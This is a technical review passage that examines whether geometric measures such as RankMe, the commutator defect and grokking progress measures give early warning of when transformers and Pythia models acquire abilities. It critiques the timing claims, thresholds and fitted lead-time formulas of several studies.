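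## How task difficulty and model size affect the gap

In Billa's small models, RankMe usually reaches its minimum within the first 1,000 steps. The length of the gap between that minimum and acquisition therefore depends almost entirely on how late the model acquires the task.

### Acquisition steps by task and size

The revised preprint lists these acquisition steps for models with 405,000 to 151 million parameters. A dash means the model never met the criterion.

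| Task and level | 405K | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25.2M | 85M | 151M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, 2 | 700 | 700 | 400 | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| Copy, 3 | 700 | 700 | 500 | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| Sort, 3 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,700 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 1,600 |
| Add, 1 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 800 |
| Add, 2 | 5,700 | 3,100 | 3,900 | 3,200 | 3,500 | 2,600 |
| Add, 3 | 7,500 | 10,500 | 6,900 | 11,500 | 7,900 | 13,000 |
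| Modulo, 1 | 3,200 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 1,300 | 1,500 | 900 |
| Modulo, 2 | 6,500 | 5,100 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,500 |
| Modulo, 3 | 16,000 | 9,100 | 8,100 | 6,200 | 6,000 | 5,800 |
| Multiply, 1 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 900 | 500 | 400 |
| Multiply, 2 | 6,900 | 5,400 | 4,700 | 4,100 | 3,500 | 3,400 |
| Multiply, 3 | – | 54,000 | 56,000 | 43,500 | 43,000 | – |

Every model acquires the copy task in 400 to 700 steps. Level 3 of the modulo task takes the smallest model 16,000 steps and the largest 5,800, so the gap shrinks from at least 15,000 steps to about 5,000.

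In relative terms, model size affects the timing of copy about as much as that of modulo, although Billa describes the timing of easy tasks as largely insensitive to size. At level 2, the largest model needs 57% as many steps as the smallest for copy and 54% as many for modulo. The effect on copy is easy to overlook because the difference is only 300 steps, compared with 3,000 for modulo.

The clearest evidence for an effect of size comes from the three smallest models, which share a learning rate, while the larger models train at a lower one. As size increases across these three, the acquisition step falls from 16,000 to 8,100 for level 3 of modulo and from 6,900 to 4,700 for level 2 of multiplication. The models with 25 and 85 million parameters need even fewer steps on both tasks, despite their lower learning rate.

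Level 3 of addition is an exception. It takes the smallest model 7,500 steps and the largest 13,000, with no steady trend in between. The lower learning rate may explain part of this. Multiplying the number of steps by the peak learning rate, as a rough correction, gives 6,900 × 0.0003 = 2.07 for the model with 7.4 million parameters and 11,500 × 0.0001 = 1.15 for the one with 25 million. By this measure, the larger model needs less training despite taking more steps. But the correction ignores the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser, and it can't explain why the model with 1.8 million parameters is slower than the smallest one at the same learning rate.

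Chance probably explains a large part of this. Billa reports typical differences of 300 to 3,600 steps across three random seeds on hard tasks, and the two published step counts for the smallest model on level 3 of addition are 12,000 apart. For level 3 of modulo, both published figures for that model are 16,000, so the trend for modulo looks more reliable than the lack of a trend for addition.

### Easy and hard relative to the model

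Billa proposes that the gap depends on how difficult a task is for a particular model. A model learns hard tasks after the initial collapse, so the geometric change comes first, but it learns easy tasks during the collapse, which leaves no gap. The same task can therefore have a gap in a small model and none in a large one.

In level 1 of multiplication, for example, the smallest model needs 1,600 steps, by which point it has seen each of the 100 possible prompts about 43 times. The largest needs 400 steps and has seen each prompt about 11 times. The smallest model finishes well after the collapse usually happens, while the largest finishes during it.

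The results also fit the rule when acquisition is dated in other ways. Billa tried several log-probability thresholds, each set at a fraction of the way from the first value to the last. The table shows the share of hard tasks, counted over all three levels, in which the RankMe minimum comes before log-probability reaches the threshold.

| Parameters | Halfway | Three quarters | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
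| 405,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 33% | 89% | 100% |
| 85 million | 22% | 78% | 100% |

In the 85-million-parameter model, the RankMe minimum comes before the halfway point in only two of nine cases. Larger models have therefore made more progress on a task by the time RankMe reaches its minimum, but they still can't do the task at the halfway point. The figure for the 7.4-million-parameter model is less certain because its RankMe checkpoints are further apart.

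The first version of the preprint included a task that was hard for only the smallest model, which acquired level 3 of parity at step 19,000, while all the larger models did so before step 800. Billa attributed this to the small model's limited capacity, since it has two layers and must combine information from eight bits. In the revised version, the smallest model acquires the task at step 1,600 and the largest at step 2,600, so the example no longer supports the rule. The revised figures provide little evidence about capacity either way, because a model can pass the new threshold on parity by guessing.

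The larger problem is circularity. If "hard" means "acquired late", the rule follows from its own definitions and the universal early collapse.

Billa's search for the minimum adds to the problem because it covers only the first 10,000 steps. Any task acquired later therefore counts as having a precursor, regardless of how its hidden states change. This applies to eight of the 142 acquisitions: three of level 3 addition, one of level 3 modulo and four of level 3 multiplication.

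The rule about relative difficulty also can't be tested using the task labels. Billa counts multiplication as a hard task at every level, although the two largest models acquire level 1 by step 500. If the gap disappears for those models at that level, one can say that the task was easy for them, and so treat an apparent exception to the claim about hard tasks as support for the rule.

A proper test needs a measure of difficulty fixed before training. The number of possible prompts and the length of the answer are easy to calculate, but neither predicts when the models acquire a task:

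| Task and level | Possible prompts | Digits in the answer | Acquisition steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, 1 | 100 | 1–2 | 400–1,600 |
| Add, 2 | 8,100 | 2–3 | 2,600–5,700 |
| Multiply, 3 | 8,100 | 3–4 | 43,000–56,000, or never |
| Copy, 3 | 100 million | 8 | 400–700 |

The copy task has by far the most prompts and the longest answers, yet the models learn it first. Two-digit addition and multiplication have the same number of prompts, but the models learn addition in a few thousand steps and need more than 40,000 for multiplication.

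The amount of computation may be a better guide. Copying only moves digits, while adding two two-digit numbers takes two single-digit additions and perhaps a carry. Multiplying them takes four single-digit products, which must then be added with the right carries. One could count these operations and predict which combinations of task and model will have a gap. One could also train a different kind of network on each task alone and record how many examples it needs. If those numbers predicted where the gap appears in the transformers, and the boundary moved towards harder tasks as the transformers grew, the results would support the rule, because either prediction could have been wrong.

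### Seven benchmarks on Pythia

Billa also measured RankMe in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The prompts covered seven benchmarks, listed here from the highest RankMe to the lowest in the two smaller models:

| Benchmark | What the prompts contain | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Random passages from the Pile | 200 |
| Logical deduction | Short syllogisms, such as one about a dog named Rex | 26 |
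| Semantics | Word analogies | 30 |
| Factual recall | Unfinished facts, such as the capital of France | 51 |
| Syntax | A choice between "is" and "are" | 36 |
| In-context learning | New labels explained by four examples | 16 |
| Arithmetic | Three solved problems and a new one | 200 |

RankMe collapses on all seven benchmarks. In the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models, it drops by 50 to 75% between step 0 and steps 64 to 128, then partly recovers. The 2.8-billion-parameter model shows the same collapse and recovery. At the end of training, the order of the benchmarks is identical in the two smaller models (rank correlation 1.0). In the largest model, arithmetic and in-context learning swap places, which lowers its correlation with the smaller models to 0.964.

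Billa attributes the order to how complex a representation each capability needs. A simpler explanation is that some prompts are more varied than others. Random passages from the Pile contain many different words and topics, while arithmetic prompts reuse the same digits and symbols, so almost any network that keeps some information about its input would produce more varied hidden states for the passages.

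The correlation between the 160-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter models is above 0.92 at 71 of the 72 checkpoints that Billa compared. These checkpoints probably include step 0, because the reported collapse starts there. If so, nearly the same order exists in networks that haven't learned anything. The correlation is lower only at step 32, where it is 0.536. That step falls during the collapse, which is the stage that matters most for the precursor claim.

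In the first version, geometric change was not a consistent early signal for individual benchmarks. RankMe changed after behaviour in the 160-million-parameter model, and the order varied by benchmark in the 410-million-parameter model. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, Billa chose 17 checkpoints between steps 50,000 and 80,000, around a known jump in arithmetic ability at about step 65,000. RankMe declined on all seven benchmarks throughout this period, and the decline for arithmetic didn't stand out.

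Billa first attributed the negative result to a mismatch between the test prompts and Pythia's training text. In the revised version, Billa instead argues that the benchmarks were too easy for Pythia, so any learning happened during the collapse.

A hard benchmark made of external prompts could help distinguish the two explanations. It should also lack a precursor if alignment is the problem, but should have one if ease is the problem, even though nobody trained the model on that format.

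The later explanation doesn't fit all the benchmarks well. RankMe reaches its minimum between about step 32 and step 256 in the two smaller models. Li and colleagues found that models at step 1,000 still produce repetitive text unrelated to the prompt, so a model is unlikely to have learned facts such as national capitals by step 256. Arithmetic at 2.8 billion parameters is a clearer counterexample, because the ability changes tens of thousands of steps after the collapse. It would count as hard under the revised definition and have a very long gap.

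The negative result may be due more to the first version's use of cross-correlation than to either explanation. The revised version treats the collapse minimum as the geometric change. By that definition, any ability that appears in Pythia after step 256 counts as having a precursor, even if its geometry and timing are not otherwise related.

### Logical deduction

Billa also tested a harder task, logical deduction, in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. RankMe on this task is lowest at step 32 and has recovered by step 1,000. The model answers 24% of the questions correctly at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000, the end of training. Billa treats step 50,000 as when the ability emerges and reports a gap of about 49,000 steps between the recovery and that point.

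This gap depends on the threshold. With the 50% threshold from the small models, acquisition would come no earlier than step 143,000, and the gap would be about 142,000 steps. If the model first reaches 50% at the last checkpoint, it can't meet the requirement of three consecutive checkpoints, so there is no acquisition step and the gap can't be calculated.

The starting point also differs, because the main experiment counts from the minimum rather than the recovery. Doing the same for Pythia would add only about 1,000 steps.

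A 24% score may not show deduction, because guessing would do about as well if each question had four or five options. The reported scores also can't all come from the 26 prompts in the first version. The 410-million-parameter model's best score is 28%, but 7 correct answers out of 26 would be 27% and 8 would be 31%. A set of 50 questions would fit all the reported scores. The standard error of a 24% score would then be about six percentage points, so a single checkpoint would be weak evidence of when the model acquired the ability.

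The hidden states of the 410-million-parameter model also collapse on logical deduction, but the model never learns the task. Its accuracy peaks at 28%, higher than the 2.8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at its supposed moment of emergence, and then falls to 4%. As an early sign of learning, the collapse is therefore correct for the larger model but a false alarm for the smaller one.

The comparison also includes a collapse without later acquisition, which is rare in the small-model experiment. One case isn't enough to estimate a reliable false-alarm rate, but it shows that collapse can occur in a model that doesn't go on to learn the task, as expected if every benchmark collapses in every model.

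### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

Large models are expensive to train, so developers would like to forecast their behaviour from small ones. Billa predicts that a model with a hundredth of the parameters should show the same geometric trajectory as the full model, and considers this confirmed for the 160-million and 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models, which differ in size by a factor of 17.5. The prediction has not yet been tested at a hundredfold difference.

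On six of the seven benchmarks, the larger model's collapse floors are within 4 to 22% of the smaller model's and tend to be slightly lower. In-context learning, which has only 16 prompts, differs by 41%. The prompts may largely determine the order of the benchmarks, so a forecast from the small model should predict the large model's RankMe better than a simple baseline, such as an untrained network or a count of the different tokens in each benchmark.

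The timing of early change in the output layer is also similar across sizes. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks the ten strongest directions of this layer's weights from one Pythia checkpoint to the next. They move most in the interval ending at step 256 in the 160-million and 1-billion-parameter models, and in the next interval, ending at step 512, in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The delay is only one checkpoint interval for a roughly 40-fold increase in size, so a small model could indicate roughly when the first reorganisation happens in a larger one.

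Small and large models can diverge later in training. Weilun Xu studied this in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026), using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three models from other families. The paper's measure, Subspace PGA, tests how well the distances between a layer's hidden states match the directions that the output layer reads, relative to random sets of directions of the same size. The result is a $z$ score, the difference from the random sets in standard deviations.

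In all ten models, the intermediate layers match the output layer far better than chance, with peak $z$ scores between 9 and 24. In the Pythia models, this match appears within the first 1,000 steps. Models with hidden states of at most 1,024 dimensions then gradually lose it in their late layers, even though their loss keeps improving. Models with at least 2,048 dimensions keep it throughout training. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score falls to −32, so the distances match the output layer much worse than random directions would.

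Weilun Xu attributes the loss to a few dominant directions that move away from those the output layer uses, hiding the information relevant to prediction without destroying it. Suppose two hidden states differ by 1 along a direction that the output layer uses and by 10 along one that it does not. The squared distance between them is 101, of which only 1 affects the prediction. Removing the unused direction leaves only the difference that matters. In models with at least 768 dimensions, removing a single dominant direction restores the match.

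This finding suggests that forecasts based on RankMe could miss a difference between small and large models. The 160-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter models that Billa compared fall on opposite sides of Weilun Xu's divide, because they have 768 and 2,560 dimensions. The order of the seven benchmarks can therefore be the same in both models even if their late layers relate differently to the output. According to Weilun Xu, neither the loss curve nor spectral metrics capture this difference, and RankMe is a spectral metric.

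The evidence for the divide is limited, though. No Pythia model has a width between 1,024 and 2,048, so the location of any boundary is uncertain. Weilun Xu's rewritten version of the paper, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (November 2026), no longer contains the claims about scale and training. It covers finished models, and Xu writes that studying how the structure arises would require following it during training.

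The rewritten paper gives another reason why two models can look alike geometrically but predict differently. It sorts the directions of the last hidden state by how strongly the output layer amplifies them, then replaces the component along the weakest 5% with its average over other texts. Across ten models, this replacement shifts the token scores less than random changes of equal length do, but on average it changes the prediction and the loss several times as much.

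Overall distance counts all tokens equally, while a prediction usually depends on a few plausible ones. If "cup" and "glass" have nearly equal scores, a small shift in the difference between them can change the prediction. The same shift between two very unlikely tokens has almost no effect. RankMe can miss such distinctions if they also produce only small differences in the hidden states.

Other measurements also fail to carry over from one size to another:

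- Ravulapalli and Chadha compared two probes on their task of tracking which entity has which job. One used directions derived from gradients and the other used the average hidden state for each answer. During training, the first probe fell behind the second in the 1-billion and 1.4-billion Pythia models, with rank correlations of about −0.9 between training step and relative accuracy. At 6.9 billion parameters, the estimate was +0.36 and not significant. The two smallest models, with their near-chance probes, could hardly have served as a guide.
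- *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) relates the geometry of hidden states to how well they predict human brain activity. The negative effect of one property, curvature, is consistently detectable only in larger models, such as the 1-billion Pythia.
- *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows individual features, directions in a model's hidden states, during training. In the 160-million Pythia model, layer 11 contributes none of the persistent features that the network relies on, whereas the layer with the same number does contribute in the 410-million model. Layer 11 is the last layer of the smaller model but lies near the middle of the larger one, so part of the difference may come from its position.

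Results from a small model can also be misleading if its training settings differ from those of the larger model. In 108 OLMo-style models, Kulkarni and colleagues found that a higher effective rank of the output layer's weights tends to accompany better performance but doesn't guarantee it, and that this rank depends on choices such as batch size. In small models, a low rank accompanies a late decline in performance but doesn't cause it. The effective rank of the last token's hidden states varied much less with these choices, so it is safer to compare between models.

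A small model could predict a large model's geometry perfectly and still mispredict its behaviour. At level 3, Billa's smallest model acquires addition 8,500 steps before modulo, while the largest acquires modulo 7,200 steps before addition. Modulo also comes first in the second-smallest model, with 1.8 million parameters, but addition comes first again at 7.4 million.

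## Early signals in grokking and other sudden transitions

In 2022, Power and colleagues first reported grokking, a late jump from memorising to generalising, in small transformers trained on a fixed set of modular arithmetic examples. The usual training curves give no warning of the jump, because until it happens a network that will generalise has much the same curves as one that never will. Once a network has memorised its examples, its training accuracy is 100% and its training loss is close to zero, so neither can improve much. Accuracy and loss on unseen test problems stay poor for thousands more steps.

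This makes grokking a good test for internal signals. Researchers can produce runs that memorise and never generalise, for example by switching off weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They can then measure how often a signal appears without the ability following, which Billa's experiment could hardly do.

### A circuit for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that a grokking network learns, then looked for the algorithm's beginnings earlier in training. Their main network is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs with one full-batch gradient step per epoch. It fits these pairs early on and generalises to the rest after about 10,000 epochs.

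The trained network treats addition as rotation:

1. The embedding matrix represents each number $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. For each frequency, this places $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$.
2. The attention and feed-forward steps combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, $w_k(a+b)$. The cosine, for example, is the product of the two inputs' cosines minus the product of their sines.
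3. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ a score made up of the terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. Every term reaches its maximum when $c$ is the correct remainder.

The network uses five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. If the five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

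Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's computation. The five frequencies correspond to ten directions in the feed-forward activations, a sine and a cosine for each. When they kept only these ten directions, the loss fell by half. When they removed only these ten, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess among 113 answers. (A circuit that needs ten directions is also a poor match for Billa's modulo floor of about 2.)

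### Progress before test accuracy rises

Applying the same ablations to earlier checkpoints gives two progress measures. Restricted loss is computed with only the five key frequencies left in the output scores, so it measures how well the circuit works on its own. Excluded loss is computed on the training examples with those frequencies removed, which shows how well the network can still do from memory.

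| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The rise in excluded loss means that the network increasingly depends on the circuit, even for examples it has already memorised. The rise begins up to 8,000 epochs before the test loss drops. The delay probably occurs because the memorised solution still contributes to the scores and interferes with the circuit's answers on new inputs. The circuit achieves a low loss with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it and eventually removes the memorised solution. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or another form of regularisation. When the training set was large enough, training and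 test loss fell together.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes how Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit. Their explanation predicted a reverse effect, "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalise. Experiments then confirmed this prediction.

Nanda and colleagues' measures are strong evidence that a gradual change precedes the sudden one, but nobody could have used them as a warning during training. An observer at epoch 1,400 would not have known which five of the 56 possible frequencies to follow. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Choosing frequencies for their final importance also guarantees that they gain importance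 at some point, though not that they do so thousands of epochs before the test loss moves.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the transition will happen. The restricted loss falls fairly smoothly, and no particular value marks when test accuracy jumps.

### Hidden progress on parities

A long plateau followed by a jump can occur without a fixed training set. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in networks that, like Billa's models, receive new examples at every step. The task is sparse parity, in which each input has $n$ bits with values of 1 or −1 and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The network isn't told which $k$ bits matter.

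If three of 50 bits determine the label, there are 19,600 possible combinations. A guess with two of the right bits and one wrong bit predicts the label no better than chance, so accuracy doesn't improve as a guess gets closer. A network could apparently succeed only by finding the right combination by luck.

Barak and colleagues found evidence against such a random search. In a random search, some runs would finish almost immediately by chance, but none did in a million trials. Runs that start from the same weights also finish at similar times, even when trained on different examples, so the starting weights largely determine how long the plateau lasts.

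The average gradient explains this. Suppose a single neuron has five inputs, two of which matter, and all its weights start at 1. By Barak and colleagues' formula, the gradient has size 0.1875 for each of the two relevant weights and 0.0625, with the opposite sign, for each of the other three. Gradient descent therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the rest from the first step, long before the network's predictions improve. With more inputs, the difference between the gradients shrinks, so the network needs more examples to learn which inputs matter.

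Barak and colleagues prove that one idealised network's error stays at or above 49% for nearly all the time before convergence. They propose tracking progress by the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. This measure grows steadily during the plateau and distinguishes a network that is learning the parity from one that is training on noise.

This measure can be computed without knowing the solution, unlike restricted loss. But like the top Hessian eigenvalue, it describes the whole network and can't be used to distinguish one task from another.

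### The commutator defect

Yongzhong Xu's commutator defect is another measure that needs no knowledge of the solution. It tests whether the order of two training updates matters. At a given checkpoint with weights $\theta_0$, the procedure is:

1. Draw two training batches, or minibatches, $A$ and $B$.
2. Update the weights on $A$, recompute the gradient, and update on $B$. Call the result $\theta_{AB}$.
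3. Go back to $\theta_0$ and do the same in the opposite order. Call the result $\theta_{BA}$.
4. Divide the distance between the two results by the lengths of the two initial updates.
5. Repeat with other minibatches, five pairs in all, and take the median.

With $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the gradients at $\theta_0$ and $\eta$ for the step size, the defect is

$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert \, \lVert \eta g_B \rVert}$$

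If the first update doesn't change the gradient of the second, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero. The gradient changes from place to place when the loss is curved, so Xu uses the defect as a measure of curvature. To leading order, the numerator is

$$\eta^2 \lVert H_B g_A - H_A g_B \rVert$$

where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the Hessians of the loss on the two minibatches.

The defect also depends on the size of the gradients. Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 0, the loss on $A$ is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, the loss on $B$ is $\tfrac12(w-3)^2$, and the step size is 0.1. Updating on $A$ and then $B$ moves the weight to 0.39, and the opposite order moves it to 0.37. The defect is this difference, 0.02, divided by the product of the initial update lengths, 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which gives about 0.67. If the minima were at 0.1 and 0.3, the curvature would be the same, but the gradients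 would be ten times smaller and the defect ten times larger. Gradients shrink as a network memorises its training set, so part of a rise in the defect could come from memorisation instead of sharper curvature.

### Lead times on SCAN and Dyck

Xu tested the measure on two tasks. In SCAN, a transformer with about 1.5 million parameters learns from 2,048 examples to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, a model with about 150,000 parameters learns from 50 sequences of brackets to predict how deeply nested each position is.

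The onset of the signal is the first step at which the defect exceeds 20 and is also more than ten times its early value. The grokking step is the first at which test accuracy reaches 98% and stays there for three consecutive evaluations. By these definitions, the onset comes before the grokking step in 11 of 11 SCAN runs and 15 of 15 Dyck runs. The SCAN count leaves out a twelfth run that grokked without a detectable onset.

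As with Billa's RankMe minimum, a perfect rate is easy to achieve if the signal always comes early. In the three Dyck runs with a learning rate of 0.001, the onset is always at step 200, while grokking comes at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500, so the onset can't be used to predict which run will grok first.

The length of the lead also depends heavily on the definition of grokking. In a separate analysis of the attention weights, Xu dates grokking to the first step with 95% test accuracy. For the same tasks, learning rates and seeds, that threshold removes most of the lead:

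| Task | Seed | Defect onset | First at 95% | Sustained 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| Dyck | 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| Dyck | 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| SCAN | 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| SCAN | 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| SCAN | 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 |

For the last Dyck run, the lead is 7,300 steps by one definition and 800 by the other. During most of the longer lead, the model had already reached 95% accuracy at least once. At a much higher learning rate, one Dyck run first passed 98% at step 900, the same step as its defect onset, but kept dropping below that threshold until step 11,900. Its official lead is 11,000 steps, but it would be zero if a single crossing counted as grokking.

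### The fitted lead time

Xu fits the SCAN results with a power law:

$$\text{lead} = 0.149 \times t_{\text{grok}}^{1.18}$$

Because the exponent is above 1, Xu concludes that slower runs give a proportionally longer warning. However, the fit breaks down at the slowest run in the data, despite an $R^2$ of 0.99.

| Grokking step | Lead from the formula | Measured lead | Onset implied by the formula | Measured onset |
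|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 970 | 900 | 730 | 800 |
| 7,000 | 5,130 | 5,300 | 1,870 | 1,700 |
| 27,000 | 25,200 | 25,000 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| 115,000 | 139,600 | 112,000 | −24,600 | 3,000 |

For runs that grok after about step 39,000, the formula gives a lead so long that the onset would come before training starts. The formula therefore can't be extrapolated to slower training.

The exponent may not reflect any special property of grokking, because we would expect an exponent slightly above 1 from any signal that appears early and varies much less than the grokking step. If the onset always came at step 1,000, a run that groks at step 2,000 would have a lead of 1,000 steps, and a run that groks at step 100,000 would have a lead of 99,000. The lead would be 99 times longer for a grokking step 50 times later, which gives an exponent of 1.17. The measured SCAN onsets do vary, but only between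 steps 700 and 3,000, while the grokking steps range from 1,700 to 115,000.

The formula also needs the grokking step as input, which is what an observer would want to know. Working backwards from the onset to that step doesn't help much, because two SCAN runs with the same learning rate both had their onset at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

### Runs that never grok

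A false positive is a run in which the signal appears but grokking does not follow. Xu reports no false positives for SCAN and Dyck on the grounds that none of six control runs without weight decay grokked, but counting the controls that grokked doesn't measure how many were false positives.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) provides better evidence from six arithmetic operations modulo 97. Networks trained with the same settings, including weight decay, grok four of the operations but never generalise on two more complicated ones, such as $a^2 + ab + b^2$. The defect rises on all six, reaching 30 to 50 times its early value on the two operations that never grok and more than 500 times on the other four. The final values separate the two groups perfectly, but the curves overlap early in training, when a warning would be useful. Xu therefore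 calls the onset of the defect's rise necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

The same paper reports a signal with fewer false alarms, based on the singular values of ten consecutive weight updates. The gap between the squares of the second and third singular values falls before grokking in all 12 runs that grok, and falls in only 1 of 12 controls. But the controls have no weight decay, so the fall might be a response to weight decay rather than a sign of approaching generalisation. Runs on the two operations that never grok despite weight decay would be a stricter control.

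### Changing the defect

Xu also intervened on training to test whether the defect plays a causal role. Two interventions raise the defect, one with a single large push to the weights and the other with repeated noise. Two others suppress updates outside the main directions in which the weights normally move, one by removing part of the gradient and the other by penalising it.

| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
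|---|---|---|---|
| One large push | No effect | No grokking | About 50% faster |
| Repeated noise | No effect | About 32% faster | About 40% faster |
| Removing other directions | No grokking | 2.3 times as long | About 50% slower |
| Penalising other directions | No grokking | No grokking | Slower |

Suppression delays or prevents grokking on all three tasks. But it also restricts where the weights can go, so this doesn't show that grokking requires a high defect. In the modular arithmetic experiments, confining the updates to 16 randomly chosen directions also prevents grokking. Partial suppression is more informative because the delay it causes depends on which directions remain at full strength. Removing three quarters of the gradient outside the main directions delays grokking by 20 to 25%, whereas using random directions instead shifts it by fewer than 50 steps.

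Raising the defect gives mixed results, from no effect in any of 27 modular arithmetic runs to a speedup of about 50% on Dyck. The 32% speedup reported for SCAN is uncertain. Xu describes it as a comparison with the fastest unmodified run, but that run grokked at about step 9,500 and the noisy one at about 8,500, a speedup of 11%. A 32% speedup implies a baseline of 12,500 steps. In the main SCAN experiment, unmodified runs at the same learning rate grokked sooner than the noisy run, at steps 6,500 to 7,200, so the variation between unmodified runs is larger than the effect of the noise.

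### A structure that forms with the ability

For some abilities, the relevant geometry may not change before the ability appears. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (presented at ICML 2026), Chaudhari trained a small transformer on synthetic text with a fixed line width. The model has to predict where each line breaks, so it must track how many characters the line already contains.

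The trained model represents this count as a position along a curve in its hidden states, with neighbouring counts next to each other. Chaudhari found that the curve forms suddenly during training, at the same time as the model begins to predict line breaks accurately.

At different points in training, Chaudhari then removed the subspace that contains the count. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve took shape, removing the subspace raised the loss more and more and made the model less likely to predict a line break. This ablation is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it shows when the model starts to use the structure. That happens as the ability appears, so the structure explains the transition but gives little advance notice.

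During the transition, the attention weights receive low-rank updates, and the loss landscape briefly has a direction of negative curvature, along which the loss falls more and more steeply. Chaudhari interprets this as an escape from a saddle point, a place where the loss is nearly flat but falls in at least one direction. Starting with smaller weights makes the transition slower. Chen and Luo's theory, which covers a simpler model with small initial weights, also predicts low-rank changes in attention.

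### Phase transitions in synthetic language

In *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) looked for similar transitions in models that learn something closer to language. They generated 25,000 artificial sentences, each labeled with parts of speech and semantic roles such as agent and patient. They then trained transformers with one, two and three layers and combined several measures at each checkpoint.

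The first measure describes the curvature of the loss. It divides the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues by the square root of their effective rank:

$$\mathcal{C}(H) = \frac{\text{Tr}(H)}{\sqrt{r_{\text{eff}}}}$$

The score is high when the loss is steeply curved and most of the curvature lies in a few directions. For example, if the sum is 100, the score is 50 for an effective rank of 4 and 20 for an effective rank of 25.

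The second is the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, which TRACE estimates from the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ between each state and its two nearest neighbours:

$$\text{ID} = \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{r_2(x_i)}{r_1(x_i)} \right)^{-1}$$

In many dimensions, the second neighbour tends to be only slightly further away than the first, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is high. Unlike RankMe, this measure can account for curvature. A line that winds through three dimensions, like the character count, has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

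In all three models, the curvature score falls from an early peak while the intrinsic dimension rises and then levels off. Aljaafari and colleagues place the phase transition where the two curves cross, around step 5,000 in the largest model and after step 30,000 in the smallest. The pattern remains when they remove the feed-forward networks or leave only one attention head.

However, the crossing is a weak way to date an event, because the two measures have different units and rescaling either one moves the point where they meet. For example, measuring the loss in bits instead of nats would multiply the curvature score by 1.44 and leave the dimension unchanged.

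The timing is also wrong for an early warning. The models' output soon respects the semantic categories, and its accuracy stabilises early in training, but probes on the hidden states show that the representations continue to reorganise long afterwards. The result is credible because probes on randomly initialised models performed at or near chance, unlike Billa's. Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that the models first learn coarse categories from surface statistics and build more abstract representations later. If so, the geometric transition accompanies a change in how the models process sentences that is largely not visible in their output accuracy.

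Estimates of mutual information, the amount of information that the hidden states share with the input or with the next layer, fluctuated too much to be useful for detecting the transition. Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlations and don't establish causation.

### Known circuits and generic measures

These measures differ in how much one must already know about the solution.

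| Measure | Knowledge needed | Computation at each checkpoint | Specific to one ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss (Nanda and colleagues) | The key frequencies of the finished network | Output scores for all input pairs and a Fourier transform | Yes |
| Removing the character count (Chaudhari) | The subspace that holds the count | A test with the subspace removed | Yes |
| Largest weight change (Barak and colleagues) | None | One comparison with the initial weights | No |
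| Commutator defect (Xu) | None | 20 forward and backward passes | Only if the minibatches come from one task |
| Curvature and dimension (TRACE) | None | Hessian estimate and nearest neighbours | No |

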